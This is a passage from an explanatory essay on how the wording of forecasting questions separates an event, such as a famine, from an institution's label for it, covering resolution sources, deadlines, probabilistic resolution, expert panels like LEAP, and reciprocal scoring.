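- She gives the IPC a 50% chance of classifying a real famine by the deadline and a 2% chance of classifying one that didn't happen, so her forecast on the declaration is 21%.
- If there is no famine, she thinks there is still a 25% chance that malnutrition passes 30%, so her forecast on the measurement is 55%.
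- She expects the panel to be right 90% of the time either way, so her forecast on the panel is 42%.

Her answer to the panel question comes closest to her belief about the famine. That question is the best of the three for an agency deciding whether to send food, if there is money for a panel, and the measurement question is the next best. A donor whose rules release money only after a classification needs the declaration question.

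### Naming the document and what it has to contain

Ambiguity often comes from a verb. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" "Expand" could mean issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger, and these could happen months apart. The company advises writers to name the document that would prove the event and to put the deadline in the question itself, so that the deadline isn't lost when someone copies the question without its notes. It also warns against paraphrasing a market's rules, which it calls the most common reason a forecast disagrees with a market "for the wrong reason".

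The source a question names can matter as much as its verb. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) gives the example of two contracts on the day's highest temperature in New York. Kalshi uses the weather station in Central Park and Polymarket uses the one at LaGuardia Airport, and their readings often differ. Even contracts that the researchers matched as equivalent differed in price by 2–4% on average, so a price gap alone doesn't show that traders have noticed a difference in the rules.

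A writer also has to decide whether a question is about what its source will report or about the world. In Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist*, a question on when the WHO would announce the end of the COVID-19 pandemic is about the source, while one on whether 2021 would be the hottest year on record "according to NASA" is about the temperature. Metaculus assumes a question is about the true answer unless the writer stresses otherwise. If its administrators judge a source defunct or inadequate, they try to replace it with an equivalent. A question meant to forecast the IPC's behaviour should therefore state that it tracks the IPC's publications regardless of what other sources report.

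Metaculus also discourages questions that depend on someone saying particular words. Its examples are when the losing candidate in the 2020 US presidential election would concede, and whether any US federal body would conclude that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. People under pressure tend to choose vague words, and then forecasters argue about whether the words count. Metaculus makes an exception for formal terms, which covers PHEIC questions but not questions about the UN "declaring" a famine, as the Good Judgment Open question on Gaza showed. Moderators also check that a question's title is neither stronger nor weaker than its criteria, and "Hantavirus outbreak by June 30?" would fail that check.

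Naming the source, the document and the label removes most of the argument about resolution, but the question will still be about the label.

### Deadlines, revisions and labels that disappear

A later deadline reduces misalignment when an institution is slow, as in the recession example, provided the question gives separate dates for the event and the announcement. But forecasters then wait longer for their scores, and the institution has more time to change its methods, leadership or focus. Gil gives such changes as a reason why proxies become less reliable over long periods.

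Question writers face a similar choice with published figures, since GDP estimates can change sign after a revision. An early estimate lets a question resolve sooner, but a later one is usually more accurate. Metaculus allows a question to resolve on the first results and its administrators to re-resolve it if the final results differ. This works when forecasters earn points, but it would be much harder on a market that has already paid out, because the winners may have withdrawn the money.

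Some labels, like OpenAI's persuasion category, no longer exist by the deadline. A question can deal with this by specifying another way to resolve it. The Forecasting Research Institute did so in its monthly survey of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). One question asked about the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, as reported by the benchmark's developer, Epoch AI. If Epoch AI changed the problems, the institute would commission a test on the April 2025 version. If that proved impossible, or there were no recent scores, it would resolve the question with at least three outside experts. Experts could also have resolved the persuasion question by applying OpenAI's old definition of High, but without OpenAI's internal test results, their judgment could have been much less reliable than the original label.

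Forecasters can also insure themselves against a cancelled question. Gil describes Augur, a prediction market whose traders could buy a share that paid out if a question turned out to be invalid. A high price for that share was a sign not to spend time on the question. But on an early version of Augur, scammers profited by creating questions they knew were invalid.

### Asking about the event and the label separately

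Gil suggests collecting forecasts on several proxies for what the asker cares about. For declarations, the most useful pair is one question on whether the event happens and another on whether the institution announces it. Metaculus's conditional pairs suit this, because people forecast one question twice, first assuming that another resolves Yes and then assuming that it resolves No. If the other question is "Will Um Baru pass the Famine thresholds?", the two forecasts of an IPC Famine classification are estimates of the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

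This makes it possible to check the forecasts against each other. In the earlier famine example, the other three numbers implied about a 14% chance that the IPC would classify a famine. If a crowd gave those three numbers but put the chance of a classification at 25%, at least one of its four forecasts must be wrong.

The format still requires someone to settle whether the famine happened, so it again needs a survey or a panel. Metaculus also annuls whichever forecast rested on the wrong assumption. If the chance of famine is 5%, it will annul the hit-rate forecast 95% of the time, so forecasters have little reason to work on the number that matters most. Gil notes that extra questions spread forecasters' attention more thinly.

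### Resolving to a probability

When the facts or the wording stay unclear, a resolver can give a probability instead of Yes or No. If the resolver's probability is r, a forecast of q can receive the average of its Yes and No scores, weighted by r:

r(1 − q)² + (1 − r)q²

The best forecast, q, then equals r, the probability at which the question resolves. If Good Judgment Open's administrators had resolved their Gaza question at 60%, the crowd's final forecast of 78% would have scored 0.272, slightly worse than the best possible score of 0.24. On a prediction market, each Yes share would pay 60 cents.

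Resolving a question to a probability r, rather than to yes or no, avoids treating a close call as a certainty. It also means that a bettor who slightly shifts the resolver's view can no longer turn a total loss into a total win. But a small distortion is easier to hide, and somebody still has to choose r. A reader also can't tell whether a resolution of 60% means that the evidence on the famine is mixed or that the evidence is clear but the wording isn't.

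### The LEAP panel's 23%

When an expert panel resolves a question, it becomes a new declaring body, and forecasters have to predict its judgment. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 339 experts that included a question about slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at most kinds of work. Respondents predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The panel will make that choice that December, and the resulting percentages will settle the question.

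The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. The report first described these as the chances that the world would most resemble each scenario, but readers objected that the question was about a share of people.

A respondent's best answer can be far from her own probability of rapid progress. Suppose she thinks rapid progress has a 12% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. LEAP scores single-number forecasts by their squared error, so her best answer is the average share she expects, 0.12 × 80% + 0.88 × 15%, or about 23%. Her best answer would be 12% if she expected the whole panel to choose correctly.

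The institute changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". The data are still unreliable, because at least one respondent admitted misreading the question and nobody knows how many others answered with their own probability of rapid progress. The institute defended the design by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a vote gives it a result to score. It also argued that asking about the group filters out the views of a stubborn individual who would choose "rapid" whatever happened.

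These are good reasons to include the question, but not to leave out the simpler one. Critics suggested also asking each expert directly for the probability of each scenario. Nobody could score the answers, but they would show what the experts believe. Here too, the direct question is about the event and the other is about the label, with the panel as the declaring body.

A later LEAP question asked for a probability, which is easier to interpret, although it is still a forecast of a vote. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The announcement gives two definitions. In the main text, AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in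 every mainly non-physical occupation, at a limited cost. In a footnote, it has to outperform the best humans on "the vast majority" of such tasks.

### Scoring without an answer

LEAP settles questions with published data where it can and with the panel's own estimates where it can't. For later surveys, the institute is considering methods that need no answer because they score people against each other's forecasts. One is reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters predict the forecasts of others. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned people to different scoring methods on questions that did have answers. Those scored on predicting other forecasters were as accurate as those scored on the real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group.

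*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, argues that this experiment was closer to a test of a different method, which scores people against a stand-in for the true answer. The paper that reported the experiment included another study, but its questions had no observable outcome, so it could only demonstrate the procedure. Reciprocal scoring also has a limit for declaration questions, since a group that shares a wrong belief about a famine would score well by agreeing.

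### Resolution councils

Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, one or more people named in a question's criteria who decide the answer. It reserves councils for questions that could be in the top 1% on the site by impact, and may replace a member who is unavailable.

A council helps most with ambiguity. Its members choose the answer that best fits the question and its criteria, so they can't fix a question whose criteria don't match what it is meant to measure. If the criteria require an official declaration, the council has to look for one, even if its members are certain that there is a famine. A council meant to judge the famine itself needs criteria about hunger and deaths. A council of one person is as exposed to pressure as the reporter whom Polymarket bettors threatened.

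### Reporting scores by type of resolution

Benchmarks could separate their questions into measurements, official acts that matter in themselves, such as a drug approval, and labels that stand for something else, such as a famine classification. They could also publish the score for always answering No beside each group's results. This would show how much of a model's success comes from institutions not acting.

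Karkar and Chopra found uneven scores across topics, which supports breaking results down but doesn't show that the type of resolution makes a difference. Comparisons are less reliable on small groups of questions. If the difference between two models' Brier scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.2, a gap of 0.015 between their average scores on FutureSearch's 1,499 questions would be about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. On 200 declaration questions, it would be about one standard error, which could easily be chance. To detect a gap that small, benchmarks would need many more declaration questions or would have to combine several rounds.

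### Has anyone tested these remedies?

No one appears to have published an experiment comparing how much forecasters' answers to declaration, measurement and panel versions of the same question reveal about the event. The advice from Metaculus and FutureSearch rests mainly on experience. FutureSearch's AI forecasters became significantly more accurate on a set of AI-written questions when they broke each one into parts, which is some indirect evidence for splitting questions. But that test measured how well they predicted the resolutions, so it doesn't show that they understood the underlying events better.

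Famines are too rare for a good experiment, so researchers could instead use the boundary between the IPC's Phase 2 and Phase 3, where there are thousands of area classifications, many with survey data behind them. They could randomly assign forecasters to predict either the official phase or the survey result, then compare both sets of forecasts with later evidence, such as deaths or malnutrition. The same test would work for AI models if the areas were classified after the models' training data ended.
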